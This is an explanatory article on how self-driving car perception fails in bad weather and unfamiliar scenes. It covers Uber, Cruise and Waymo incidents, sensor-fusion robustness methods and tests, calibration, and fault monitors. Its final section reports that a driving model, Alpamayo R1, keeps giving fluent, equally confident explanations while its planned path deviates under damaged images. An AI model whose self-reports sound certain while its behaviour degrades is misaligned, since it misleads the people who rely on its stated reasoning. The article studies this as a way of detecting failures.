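|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Misclassification, then misprediction; braking limits added to the harm | Yes, the design ignored people crossing away from crosswalks |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Misprediction | Partly, since the front half was hidden |
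| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Misclassification, then a bad decision | Yes |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unclear; possibly missed detection | Probably not |
| Waymo, school buses | Misprediction, then a bad decision | No, a software update caused it |
| Waymo, flooded road | Bad decision | Yes, with depth unknown |
| Waymo, construction zones | Misclassification in Phoenix; unclear elsewhere | Partly |
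| Waymo, traffic break | Unclear | Yes |
| Waymo, officer's signal | Bad decision after losing sight of the officer | Yes |
| Waymo, power outage | Excessive caution | Yes, because of the scale |

Perception failed in Tempe, in the Cruise dragging crash, and in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise the closure signs. None of these failures is known to have started with fog, glare or a damaged sensor. They are good evidence that driverless cars struggle with unfamiliar situations, but they don't confirm that any of these cars relied too much on a sensor that had become unreliable.

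The records would probably not reveal such a failure if it had happened. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of a defect, and Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones. Elsewhere on the forms, Waymo described what the cars did and sometimes which priorities were wrong, but not what each sensor registered. Even the NTSB, which had Uber's cooperation and a replay of the sensor data, published only one sentence on how the software ranked its sensors.

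Confirmed cases may also be lacking because companies keep their cars out of the worst weather. Uber's operational design domain excluded heavy rain and snow, and Waymo now avoids places where floods are likely. These restrictions prevent some sensor failures, but they also leave little evidence from public roads of how the cars would perceive their surroundings in those conditions.

### Waymo's safety record

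Waymo responds to its critics by saying that its cars crash far less than people do. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter. In late 2025 it claimed 91% and 80%, along with 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, as BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports. These comparisons are Waymo's own, but Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* provides some independent support. The newspaper analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

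In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said in a public statement that the car had detected the child immediately and slowed from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact, which would have removed more than 85% of its kinetic energy. If this account is accurate, perception worked, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

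Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. But eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in eleven entries. The entries are rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so eleven events in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 trips. But most of those trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane, and Waymo hasn't published how often its cars met one and handled it correctly.

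Waymo's crash statistics, like Tesla's overall figures, can be accurate even if its cars are unreliable in one kind of place, such as construction zones.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Phil Koopman questions the credibility of Waymo's process for validating quick fixes and asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to correct. He wrote this after the June recall, and the freeway incursions in October and November strengthen his criticism. A fix that works on the recorded incidents may fail at the next construction site, where the cones, signs and lights are arranged differently.

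## Which fusion designs and training methods hold up better?

Engineers can make a fused detector less fragile by broadening its training, letting its sensor weights change with the conditions, repairing damaged data before fusion, or retraining the detector after deployment. With any of these remedies, the detector should at minimum score as well with a damaged sensor as with that sensor switched off. If it scores lower, it still gives the damaged sensor too much weight. Some detectors designed for robustness don't meet this standard.

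### Training with missing or damaged data

Sensor dropout withholds data from one sensor type at random during training, so the network learns to find objects without it. UniBEV was trained this way. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to BEVFusion, which normally trains with both sensors present. The modified network averages the camera and lidar feature maps with equal weights when both sensors work, and passes one map on unchanged when the other is missing. The same later layers then process the result. Each recorded moment appeared three times in training, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

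| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

Dropout adds 8 points when the cameras are missing and 19 when the lidar is. Performance barely drops when both work, with the nuScenes detection score falling from 70.3 to 69.7. With cameras alone, UniBEV is still much better. Essl and colleagues suspect that this comes from how UniBEV places image features on the map. Another possible reason is that they froze the networks that process each sensor's raw data, so dropout could not improve the camera network.

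Software can easily recognise a missing sensor because no data arrive. Damaged data are harder to recognise, and dropout helps much less with them. Essl and colleagues tested lost lidar beams, fog, motion blur, and misalignment in space and time, each at three severities. Averaged over these tests, the detector trained with dropout scored 53.2, against 52.7 for BEVFusion. It kept 76.8% of its score on clean data, against 74.9% for BEVFusion, but part of that difference comes from its lower clean score.

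The new detector could ignore a corrupted sensor if the corruption were flagged, but the paper describes no way of detecting it. This matters because corrupted data can reduce accuracy more than losing the sensor entirely. Dropout training enabled UniBEV to work without lidar, but not to detect when it should ignore lidar data. Its detection score is 39.8 with the most severe loss of lidar beams, lower than the 42.4 it reaches with no lidar at all.

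#### Simulated damage

Training on damaged data can teach a network to recognise the damage. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, add a small correcting network to an already trained detector, just after fusion, and train only that network. Its first part rescales the fused features to undo overall changes such as those caused by darkness. The second part estimates how reliable each cell of the bird's-eye-view map is. It learns this from the share of lidar points that remain after simulated damage, so a cell that keeps 3 of its 12 points has a training target of 0.25. The third part fills in features where the estimated reliability is low.

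The software damages the images in 30% of training samples and, independently, the lidar data in 30%, so 49% of samples stay intact and 9% have both types of data damaged. The correcting network changes almost nothing at first, so training starts from the detector's original behaviour. BEVFusion's mAP on intact data rises from 69.2 to 69.5, but each calculation takes 8% longer.

On severe versions of the eight kinds of damage used in training, BEVFusion gains between 0.7 and 5.4 points. Its largest gain is for lost lidar beams, but that only raises its score from 12.1 to 17.5. UniBEV improves from 25.6 to 33.8 in the same test, still slightly below the 35.0 it scores with cameras alone. UniBEV therefore misses the minimum standard even after training on this exact kind of damage. BEVFusion meets it, but only because it detects almost nothing with cameras alone.

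Dong, Thakkar and colleagues also tested BEVFusion in simulated weather from the 2023 benchmark by Dong, Kang and colleagues. The correcting network raised its mAP from 62.8 to 65.5 in snow and from 54.1 to 67.9 in fog. The gain in fog is more than twice as large as any gain on the types of damage the network was trained on. Those types included hazy images and missing distant lidar points, which resemble the effects of fog, but such a large gain still needs an independent check. The gains in the nuScenes detection score are even less certain. On intact data, the score rises from 59.7 to 71.2, but Essl and colleagues measured 70.3 for BEVFusion without correction, so the baseline of 59.7 is probably too low.

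### Weights that follow reliability

Attention can reweight the sensors for each input, but with ordinary training it may never learn to lower the weight of a failing sensor. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) combines attention with a systematic form of sensor dropout. Its network, ASF, uses a camera, a lidar and a 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

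A separate network for each sensor first turns its data into a bird's-eye-view map, and all the maps are the same size. ASF divides the maps into patches about 0.8 m wide. For every patch, a small network for each sensor converts the features into a list of numbers in a common format, so that they can be compared across sensors. ASF compares each sensor's list k with a learned reference list q. In simplified form, the sensor's score is q·k/√d, where d is the length of the lists. The attention formula given earlier turns the three scores into weights that add up to 1, and the fused features are the weighted sum of the three lists. A final step normalises the fused features, so that later layers receive numbers of similar size whichever sensors contributed.

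For example, comparison scores of 3 for the lidar, 2 for the radar and 0 for the camera give weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If snow blocks the lidar in one patch and its score there falls to 0, the radar's weight rises to 0.79. Each patch has its own weights, so the blockage need not affect the rest of the map.

The reference list stays fixed after training, so ASF still depends on having learned which features to score low. Training minimises the sum of the detection losses for all seven possible combinations of the three sensors. This raised ASF's score for saloon cars from 77.5 to 79.3 with all sensors working. ASF also needs fairly little computation, because it compares only the three patches at the same place instead of every patch with every other. With three sensors it processes 13.5 frames a second, above the 10 that Paek and Kong give as a typical requirement.

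#### ASF in real snow

Paek and Kong tested ASF on K-Radar, a dataset that includes recordings made in real rain, fog, sleet and snow. The table shows average precision for saloon cars, and every row uses the same trained network.

| State of the sensors | All weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| All working | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| Camera damaged | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| Camera missing | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| Lidar damaged | 58.9 | 58.2 |
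| Lidar missing | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Radar missing | 76.4 | 57.1 |

For saloon cars, ASF meets the minimum standard of doing at least as well with a damaged sensor as with that sensor removed. For buses and lorries it doesn't always do so; in heavy snow, it scores 54.8 with a damaged lidar and 56.5 with no lidar. The saloon-car result for the camera is also weak evidence, because the camera adds only 2 points even when it works, and a network that barely uses a sensor is barely affected when it fails. Damaging the lidar lowers the score by 20 points. The damage also consisted largely of lost data, which a network can probably discount more easily than a convincing false echo.

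In heavy snow, removing the radar lowers ASF's score by almost 9 points, compared with 3 over all weather. Radar alone scores 56.5 in heavy snow, more than its 47.3 overall, so ASF still has one good sensor in those conditions.

Paek and Kong also compared ASF with L4DR, a detector that uses lidar and 4D radar, under a stricter overlap rule. ASF scored 73.6 to L4DR's 53.5 over all weather, and 66.4 to 37.0 in heavy snow. But it also led by 19 points in normal weather, so about two-thirds of its 29-point lead in heavy snow could come from being a better detector in general, and only the rest from coping better with snow.

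#### More sensors or better weights?

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) adds radar and a gated near-infrared camera to the usual colour camera and lidar. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen range of distances returns. To photograph objects 50 m away, it waits a third of a microsecond. Light scattered back by nearby fog arrives before the shutter opens, so it doesn't obscure the picture. The fog still weakens the light on its way out and back.

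SAMFusion uses attention to enrich each sensor's features with features from the others, and then combines lidar and radar on the map according to distance. The lidar's weight is

f = exp(−(d/2σ²)²),

where d is now the distance from the car and σ is a number learned in training. The radar's weight is 1 − f, so radar counts for more far away, where lidar points are sparse. This formula contains no measure of the weather. At any given distance, it divides influence between lidar and radar in the same way in fog as in clear air, and the network can respond to fog only through its other parts.

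Palladin and colleagues tested SAMFusion on real recordings from northern Europe. For pedestrians 50 to 80 m away, it scored 34.3 in fog and 41.5 in snow, while the best detectors using only lidar and a colour camera scored 17.1 and 25.8. Because SAMFusion had two extra sensors, this comparison alone can't show whether its design helped. Tests of partial versions separate the effect of the design from that of the extra sensors for pedestrians at the same distance, but the results are split by day and night, not by weather. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

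| Version | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera and lidar | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| All four sensors, but only lidar proposes objects | 28.9 | 22.3 |
| Radar also proposes objects; measured depth places image features | 29.5 | 24.0 |
| Lidar and radar weighted by distance | 35.6 | 26.9 |
| Gated camera also proposes objects | 40.2 | 27.1 |

Supplying data from all four sensors adds only 0.3 points by day when the lidar alone proposes objects. As described earlier, TransFusion has the same problem because it can't use its cameras to find an object that the lidar missed. Weighting by distance adds 6 points, and proposals from the gated camera add almost 5 more.

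SAMFusion's advantage hardly extends to cars. For cars 50 to 80 m away at night, it scores 44.4, while SECOND, an older lidar-only detector, scores 48.5. Palladin and colleagues point out that the dataset's annotators excluded cars with fewer than five lidar points, so the test leaves out many cases where the other sensors should help most. That can explain a small gain, but not why a detector with four sensors does worse than one with lidar alone.

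#### Teaching a network which pixels to ignore

Snow on a lens may cover one part of an image and leave the rest clear, so a single weight for the whole camera is too crude. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) estimates the reliability of each image region. It adds a camera to already trained detectors that use lidar and 4D radar, without retraining them.

No dataset records which pixels are reliable, so the researchers first sorted K-Radar's 58 recordings into 21 with clear images, 28 with partly obscured ones and 9 with fully obscured ones. They then trained two small networks to score how similar the image features at a point are to the lidar and radar features there, with a target of 1 for clear images and 0 for fully obscured ones. In a partly obscured image, the score indicates which regions still match the lidar and radar data. Slight misalignment could spoil this comparison, so the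 software searches a small window of pixels for the best match.

A third network learns to predict these similarities from the image alone. On the road, it produces a reliability score R between 0 and 1 for each region and multiplies the image features there by 0.2 + 0.8R. Features in a region with a score of 0.1 therefore keep 28% of their strength.

Park and colleagues applied this to L4DR. The table shows average precision for saloon cars under the stricter overlap rule.

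| Images | No camera | Camera added, no reliability estimate | Camera added, with RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50.9 | 55.9 | 58.0 |
| Partly obscured | 54.9 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| Fully obscured | 43.1 | 42.7 | 43.6 |

Without a reliability estimate, the camera improves detection when images are clear and slightly worsens it when they are obscured. With RAF, the camera no longer worsens detection in obscured images, and it improves detection when they are only partly obscured. When snow, rain or fog covers the whole image, RAF can only discard it, so the score is about the same as with lidar and radar alone. Over all images, L4DR's score rose from 53.5 to 57.4, but its speed fell from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second.

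Learning the reliability map from detection errors alone, without the similarity targets, lowered L4DR's score from 54.2 to 53.2 and another detector's from 39.1 to 33.1. So a network that can ignore bad pixels doesn't necessarily learn to. ASF learns its weights without such targets and still does well, perhaps because it trains on every combination of sensors.

RAF's comparison omits ASF, which scores 73.6 on what appears to be the same test, well above RAF's 57.4. The two papers give identical scores for L4DR, which supports comparing their results directly. Park and colleagues also tested their own version of SAMFusion on K-Radar, without the gated camera or the radar's height measurements, and it scored only 36.8. A rival group's adaptation may understate the design's performance, but the low score suggests that SAMFusion's results depend heavily on its gated camera.

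### Repairing the data before fusion

Instead of reducing the weight of a damaged image, software can try to restore it. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, do this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. During training, the software mixes a clear image x with random noise ε,

xₜ = √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε,

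where a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The network receives the noisy mixture together with a weather-damaged version of the same image, and learns to predict the noise. To restore a new image, it starts from noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by the damaged image.

Next, a detector draws boxes around objects in the restored image. The software transfers these boxes to the lidar data, and another network adds points inside them, adding more to objects that have few. A fusion module combines the image and lidar features and corrects small misalignments between them.

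He et al. built this system, DiffFusion, on the fused detector Focals Conv. They tested it on KITTI-C, the version of KITTI with simulated damage. The table gives average precision for detecting cars at moderate difficulty and includes PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar.

| Condition | Focals Conv | DiffFusion | PV-RCNN (lidar only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85.9 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 60.3 | 51.6 |
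| Fog | 44.6 | 73.4 | 79.5 |
| Strong sunlight | 81.0 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Restoration recovers most of the loss in fog and much of the loss in rain, and it lowers the score by less than a point in clear conditions. The DiffFusion paper claims the best results under all the tested conditions, but in its own figures for fog, DiffFusion still scores 6 points below PV-RCNN. Restoration also slows the detector from 6.2 to 4.3 frames a second on a powerful graphics card, while KITTI's lidar completes ten scans a second.

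He and colleagues then applied detectors trained on KITTI to 442 recordings of real fog without retraining them. DiffFusion, which combines restoration and fusion, scored 31.9, and Focals Conv scored only 4.3. SECOND, an older detector that uses only lidar, scored 30.5, just 1.4 points below DiffFusion. PV-RCNN, the best in simulated fog, scored 13.8. The real recordings also came from different sensors and streets than KITTI's, so fog isn't the only cause of these low scores. Still, the two lidar detectors ranked in the opposite order in simulated fog, which is a reason not to choose a detector by its score there.

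Restoration can also make the sensors' errors coincide more often. In the earlier pedestrian example, the camera and lidar both raised a false alarm in 0.05% of empty places, assuming their errors were independent. If software adds lidar points wherever the camera reports an object, that rate could rise to as much as 5%, the camera's own false-alarm rate. The later layers would then treat the camera's mistake as if the lidar had also detected an object. The scores from He and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

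### Adapting to a new sensor

A manufacturer that changes a car's lidar can record drives with the new sensor, but labeling those recordings by hand is expensive. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Yang, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests whether an intact camera can replace the human labels. Yang trained UniBEV on nuScenes with all 32 lidar beams, then reduced them to 8.

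In one method, the camera branch detects objects in the new recordings, and the software retrains the lidar branch using only the confident detections as pseudo-labels, which it treats as correct answers. In the other method, a network learns to predict the 32-beam lidar features from the camera features while good lidar data are still available. After the change, its predictions serve as targets for the lidar branch, so that the features from 8 beams become more like those from 32.

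Pseudo-labels improved the lidar branch's mAP by 13.1%, and predicted features improved it by 5.6%. According to Yang, the predicted features reproduced the rough layout of a scene but not the precise positions needed for a high mAP. This may be because cameras often find objects but misjudge their distance, as earlier results for camera branches showed. Pseudo-labels have the same weakness, but retraining on many of them partly averages out the distance errors if those errors scatter evenly. A camera that always overestimates distance would pass that error on to the lidar branch.

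The method assumes that the new environment leaves the camera unaffected. That is reasonable when the change is a new lidar but not when it is fog, which would degrade the camera's labels as well as the lidar data. The camera also can't label what it doesn't detect. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, 22.4% of the objects were found only by the lidar detector. If retraining treats every unlabeled place as empty, the lidar branch could learn to ignore objects it used to find.

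#### How a detector can reinforce its own mistakes

A detector can also learn from its own predictions without help from another sensor, but this is more dangerous. Suppose the software turns every detection with a confidence above 0.6 into a label and treats everything else as background. In a new kind of fog, the detector reports a car with a confidence of 0.7 where there is only fog, and a real cyclist with a confidence of 0.5. The false car becomes a label, so retraining might raise its confidence to 0.8. The cyclist is treated as background, so retraining might lower its confidence to 0.4. In the next round, the software is more likely to label similar patches of fog as cars and treat similar cyclists as background.

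A higher threshold removes some false labels but turns more real objects into background. It also can't remove the detector's high-confidence mistakes. As training continues, the detector fits its own labels more closely, so the training loss falls even as accuracy gets worse. Yang calls this a "vicious circle" and uses the camera's predictions to break it. This works only while the camera is reliable and makes different mistakes from the lidar.

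Test-time adaptation applies the same principle while the system is in use, changing the network's parameters as new data arrive. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues propose it as an extension of their correcting network. They train that network to give undamaged data a reliability near 1, and they suggest using the same rule to recalibrate it on the road. But data collected on the road aren't labeled as damaged or undamaged. If the software mistook fogged data for undamaged data, the rule would make it rely on them more. Engineers could limit such errors by keeping the original parameters and testing each update on labeled recordings before the car uses it. These tests would show whether the detector had become worse at what it could already do, but they couldn't show whether it had improved in new conditions unless the recordings included them.

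### How far the claims of robustness go

All these methods improve on some baseline, but the tests differ in difficulty. The table shows whether each method's training included similar damage, whether its developers tested it in real bad weather, and how much it improved in the most relevant test where several sensors degraded together.

| Method | Similar damage in training? | Real bad weather? | Gain when several sensors degraded |
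|---|---|---|---|
| SB-BEVFusion | Missing sensors only | No | 1 point in the heaviest simulated fog |
| Correcting network (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues) | Yes | No; 200 real frames, by day and at night | 14 points in simulated fog |
| ASF | Yes | Yes | 29 points in heavy snow, against 19 in normal weather |
| SAMFusion | Apparently yes | Yes | 17 points for distant pedestrians in fog, with two extra sensors |
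| RAF | Yes | Yes | Under 1 point with fully obscured images |
| DiffFusion | Similar weather in images | Yes, fog | 29 points in simulated fog, but below lidar alone |
| Camera pseudo-labels (Yang) | Adapts to the damage itself | No | Not tested |

Most of these methods were trained on much the same damage they were tested on. K-Radar's training recordings cover various kinds of weather, so ASF and RAF could learn how snow affects each sensor from recordings of real snow. Their results are good evidence for collecting such recordings, but weaker evidence that the methods would cope with a dust storm or a type of sensor fault that the recordings lack. DiffFusion's test in real fog comes closest to testing a method in an unfamiliar environment, and there it barely beat a lidar-only detector.

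Real weather also seldom degraded every sensor. Heavy snow left ASF's radar largely intact, and SAMFusion had a camera designed to see through fog. These shifts were one-sided or nearly so, and the results show that a network can learn to use a good sensor when the others fail. SB-BEVFusion used only lidar and cameras, and the heaviest fog probably affected both. In that fog, its detection score was 35.7, compared with 34.5 for BEVFusion.

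Dong, Thakkar and colleagues tested their correcting network on the road with 200 frames. BEVFusion's score improved from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night, but 200 frames are too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers took them all from drives with one car in clear weather, and frames from the same drive often show the same vehicles, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

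### What no reweighting can restore

Even with perfect sensor weights, the quality of the sensor data limits how accurate the fused estimate can be. Suppose fog raises the lidar's typical distance error to 3 m and the camera's to 5 m. If the errors are independent and neither sensor is biased, the best possible weights give an error of 2.6 m, compared with 0.45 m in the earlier clear-weather example. Under the same assumptions, adding a radar with an error of 2 m reduces this to 1.6 m.

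The same limit applies to restoration. If g is any processing of the readings z₁ and z₂, then

I(x; g(z₁, z₂)) ≤ I(x; z₁, z₂),

so the processed data can't contain more information about the scene x than the readings did. A restoration network also draws on what it learned from other streets, and this helps when faint traces of an object remain. When a pedestrian has left no trace in any sensor, the most plausible restoration is an empty road.

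To detect that pedestrian, the car needs another source of information, such as a sensor that the fog affects less or an earlier frame in which the pedestrian was visible. Otherwise it must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its sensors can still detect people. If that distance is 15 m, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can go no faster than about 41 km/h.

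## Can a car tell that its perception has become unreliable?

A car can slow down for poor visibility only if its software detects that visibility is poor. The confidence score that a detector gives each object it reports is an unreliable warning, because in unfamiliar conditions the score often stays high while the detector makes more mistakes. A car that slows down only when these scores fall may therefore keep its speed when its perception gets worse.

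### Why confidence is a poor guide

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine out of ten detections with a confidence of 0.9 are real objects. Researchers usually sort the detections into bins of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The result is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

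where n_b is the number of detections in bin b and N is the total. If 1,000 detections have a confidence of 0.9 and only 700 are correct, the gap in that bin is 20 percentage points.

Training pushes a network's confidence to match its accuracy on the recorded drives, but it doesn't constrain the network's output on other data. Many networks turn an internal score s into a confidence with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If a typical car in the recordings scores 2, its confidence is 0.88. If fog or a new sensor then doubles the features behind that score, the score rises to 4 and the confidence to 0.98, although no training example had such features. The score measures how far the data lie from the boundary between "car" and "not a car", and data unlike anything in the training set can still lie far from it.

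In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of this problem. They applied 16 kinds of distortion to photographs, each at five strengths, and also tested networks on altered text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the data moved further from the training data, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. When they showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still produced confident answers, though none could be right. The table shows calibration errors, in percentage points, across all the distorted versions of a dataset of small photographs.

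| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Ten networks averaged | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant that engineers choose on familiar data. A constant of 1.5 turns a score of 3 into 2, which lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.88. The constant is the same on a clear day and in fog, so the correction helps with mild distortions but much less with severe ones. On the altered advertising data, it made the predicted probabilities worse than the uncorrected ones.

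Detectors for driving show the same effect. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes and on the simulated damage from *MultiCorrupt*. The damage raised the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6 to 13.0 points and the lidar detector's from 15.5 to 22.5. A correction fitted separately for each class of object on intact data reduced the errors on that data to 3.0 and 1.9 points, but left errors of 7.4 and 7.1 points on damaged data. The correction still helped on damaged data, but an engineer who had tested it only on intact data would have expected much smaller errors.

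One recent test in real weather seems to contradict this. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. Two became less well calibrated in all four conditions. The other three, all versions of the popular detector YOLO, kept a calibration error of about 1 to 2 points, even at night, when their mAP fell by more than half.

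The way calibration error is averaged may explain part of this result. If 95% of a detector's boxes have a confidence of about 0.01 and are nearly all wrong, their confidence almost matches their accuracy. The other 5% could be overconfident by 20 points and the overall error would still be only about 2 points. Calibration error also leaves out objects that the detector missed, so even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss a pedestrian without giving any warning. The newest YOLO version found 55% of the people in the clear images and 36% of those in the night images, where its calibration error was 1.4 points.

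### Other warning signals

#### Disagreement among trained models

Engineers can train a group of networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. If five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, they broadly agree. If they give 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.5, and the wide spread indicates that the training data did not determine the answer. Ensembles held up best in most of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling the size of a single network did not help in the same way.

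Five networks need about five times the computation of one, and in 3D detection their outputs are hard to combine. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran six camera detectors and merged boxes that lay close together. The mAP fell from 38.3 to 33.2 and calibration got slightly worse, because the merging also combined boxes from separate neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones.

An ensemble misses errors that all its members share. If dense nearby echoes always came from solid objects in the training recordings, all five networks may agree that a patch of fog is a car. Ovadia and colleagues found an extreme case in a test on bacterial DNA, where most of the species were absent from the training data. The ensemble did better than the other methods, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

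#### Distance from the training data

Software can also measure how much an input resembles the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The camera detector in *Query2Uncertainty* describes each possible object with 256 numbers. A simple measure of unfamiliarity is

D² = Σ ((fᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is one of these numbers, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation among correctly detected objects in the training set. If the numbers are independent and follow the normal curve, a familiar object scores about 256, give or take 23, so a score of 400 would be a strong warning.

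Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted a more flexible model of the same kind and adjusted the confidence for each object according to how familiar the object was. On damaged data, the adjustment reduced the camera detector's remaining calibration error only from 7.4 to 7.2 points. It helped more when the city changed, reducing the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points for a detector trained in Boston and tested in Singapore.

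This measure misses familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as the cones that closed freeway lanes to Waymo's cars, because each cone may look just like those in the training set. A car with unusual paint may also score as unfamiliar even though the detector has located it correctly.

#### Disagreement between sensors

A car with several kinds of sensor can check whether they report the same objects, but they disagree constantly, even in ordinary driving. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors disagreed about 31% of objects, meaning that one found the object and the other missed it. The recordings contain about 31 labeled objects per frame, so that is almost ten disagreements per frame. Even within 10 m of the car, the detectors disagreed about 24% of objects. A useful monitor therefore has to compare the current rate of disagreement with the normal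 rate for objects of that kind at that distance.

Checking whether the sensors disagree can't reveal an object that both miss. Both detectors missed 31% of the objects, compared with the 21% expected if their misses were independent. Distance explains much of the difference, since both missed 58% of objects more than 50 m away. But even within 10 m, both missed an object about 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Some of these missed objects did get a box, but it was too badly placed to count as a detection. Dense fog makes shared misses more common, so sensor disagreement can be least informative when both sensors are performing worst.

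Even a correct alarm may not identify which sensor is faulty. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about cameras and radar, and suggests also checking new readings against predictions based on earlier ones. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, treat detecting a fault and identifying it as separate problems. One of their methods looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the failed checks. If lidar and radar both detect a lorry ahead but the camera shows an empty road, a faulty camera is a simpler explanation than faults in both lidar and radar.

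In fog, the same reasoning can identify the wrong sensor as faulty. If the camera and lidar both miss the lorry and only the radar detects it, the explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) gives an example in which consistency checks can identify a faulty component with certainty only if there is a single fault. A car that also measures visibility could avoid this mistake by treating fog as one cause that affects both the camera and the lidar.

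Consistency checks are at least fast. Antonante and colleagues added theirs to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and tested them in a simulator. The checks typically took less than 5 milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they gave enough warning to stop the car before a collision. But the researchers had created the faults themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how well the checks detect faults nobody anticipated.

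#### Direct checks of the sensors

The simplest monitors look for signs of a blocked or dazzled sensor. Low sun drives camera pixels to their maximum reading, so software can count the pixels at that level. Fog and dirt reduce contrast, so it can also measure how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. A patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt on the lens. For a lidar, software can check whether each direction returns the usual number of echoes and count how many come from the first few metres. Many points at exactly the same position also indicate a fault. Such checks have to work early enough for a driver to respond, as NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's degradation detection illustrates.

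These checks don't detect an unfamiliar situation if the sensors capture it clearly. In a traffic break like the one on Interstate 280, the images can be sharp and the lidar data complete, so every sensor passes its check, but the software may still be unable to determine what the car should do. A car therefore needs checks for unfamiliar situations as well as checks on its sensors, because the two catch different failures.

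### When the model's explanation changes

Changes in the written explanations of Alpamayo R1, the camera-only driving model described earlier, may also signal that its perception has become unreliable. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared the model's explanations for intact images with those for damaged versions of the same images, counting even a one-word difference as a change. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping distance from a vehicle ahead to continuing in the lane because nothing needed attention.

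The explanations differed in 5,443 of the 15,968 pairs. The planned path deviated from the path for intact images by an average of 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same. By the conversion given earlier, these correspond to constant gaps of about 2.7 m and 0.5 m on the road.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and path deviation, but it is based on only eight points, each the average for one type of image damage. Averaging over 1,996 drives removes nearly all the variation between individual drives. For individual pairs, the correlation is 0.53, so changed explanations account for about 28% of the variation in path deviation. The lower correlation is the relevant one because a car has to judge one situation at a time.

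Both correlations also measure deviation from the model's own earlier path, not from the human driver's path. The correlation between the share of changed explanations and the increase in error relative to the human's path is about 0.8, calculated from the paper's averages for the same eight types of damage. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but barely increased this error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj regard that as a possible early warning, but it could equally be a false alarm.

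Using a changed explanation as an alarm for path deviations above the paper's 5 m threshold caught 79% of those deviations under the mildest noise and raised false alarms in 4% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63% and raised false alarms in 27%. The researchers suspect that when the images become very poor, the model defaults to common phrases, so its text stays fluent and plausible while its path goes wrong. Its explanations also sounded just as certain with damaged images as with intact ones.

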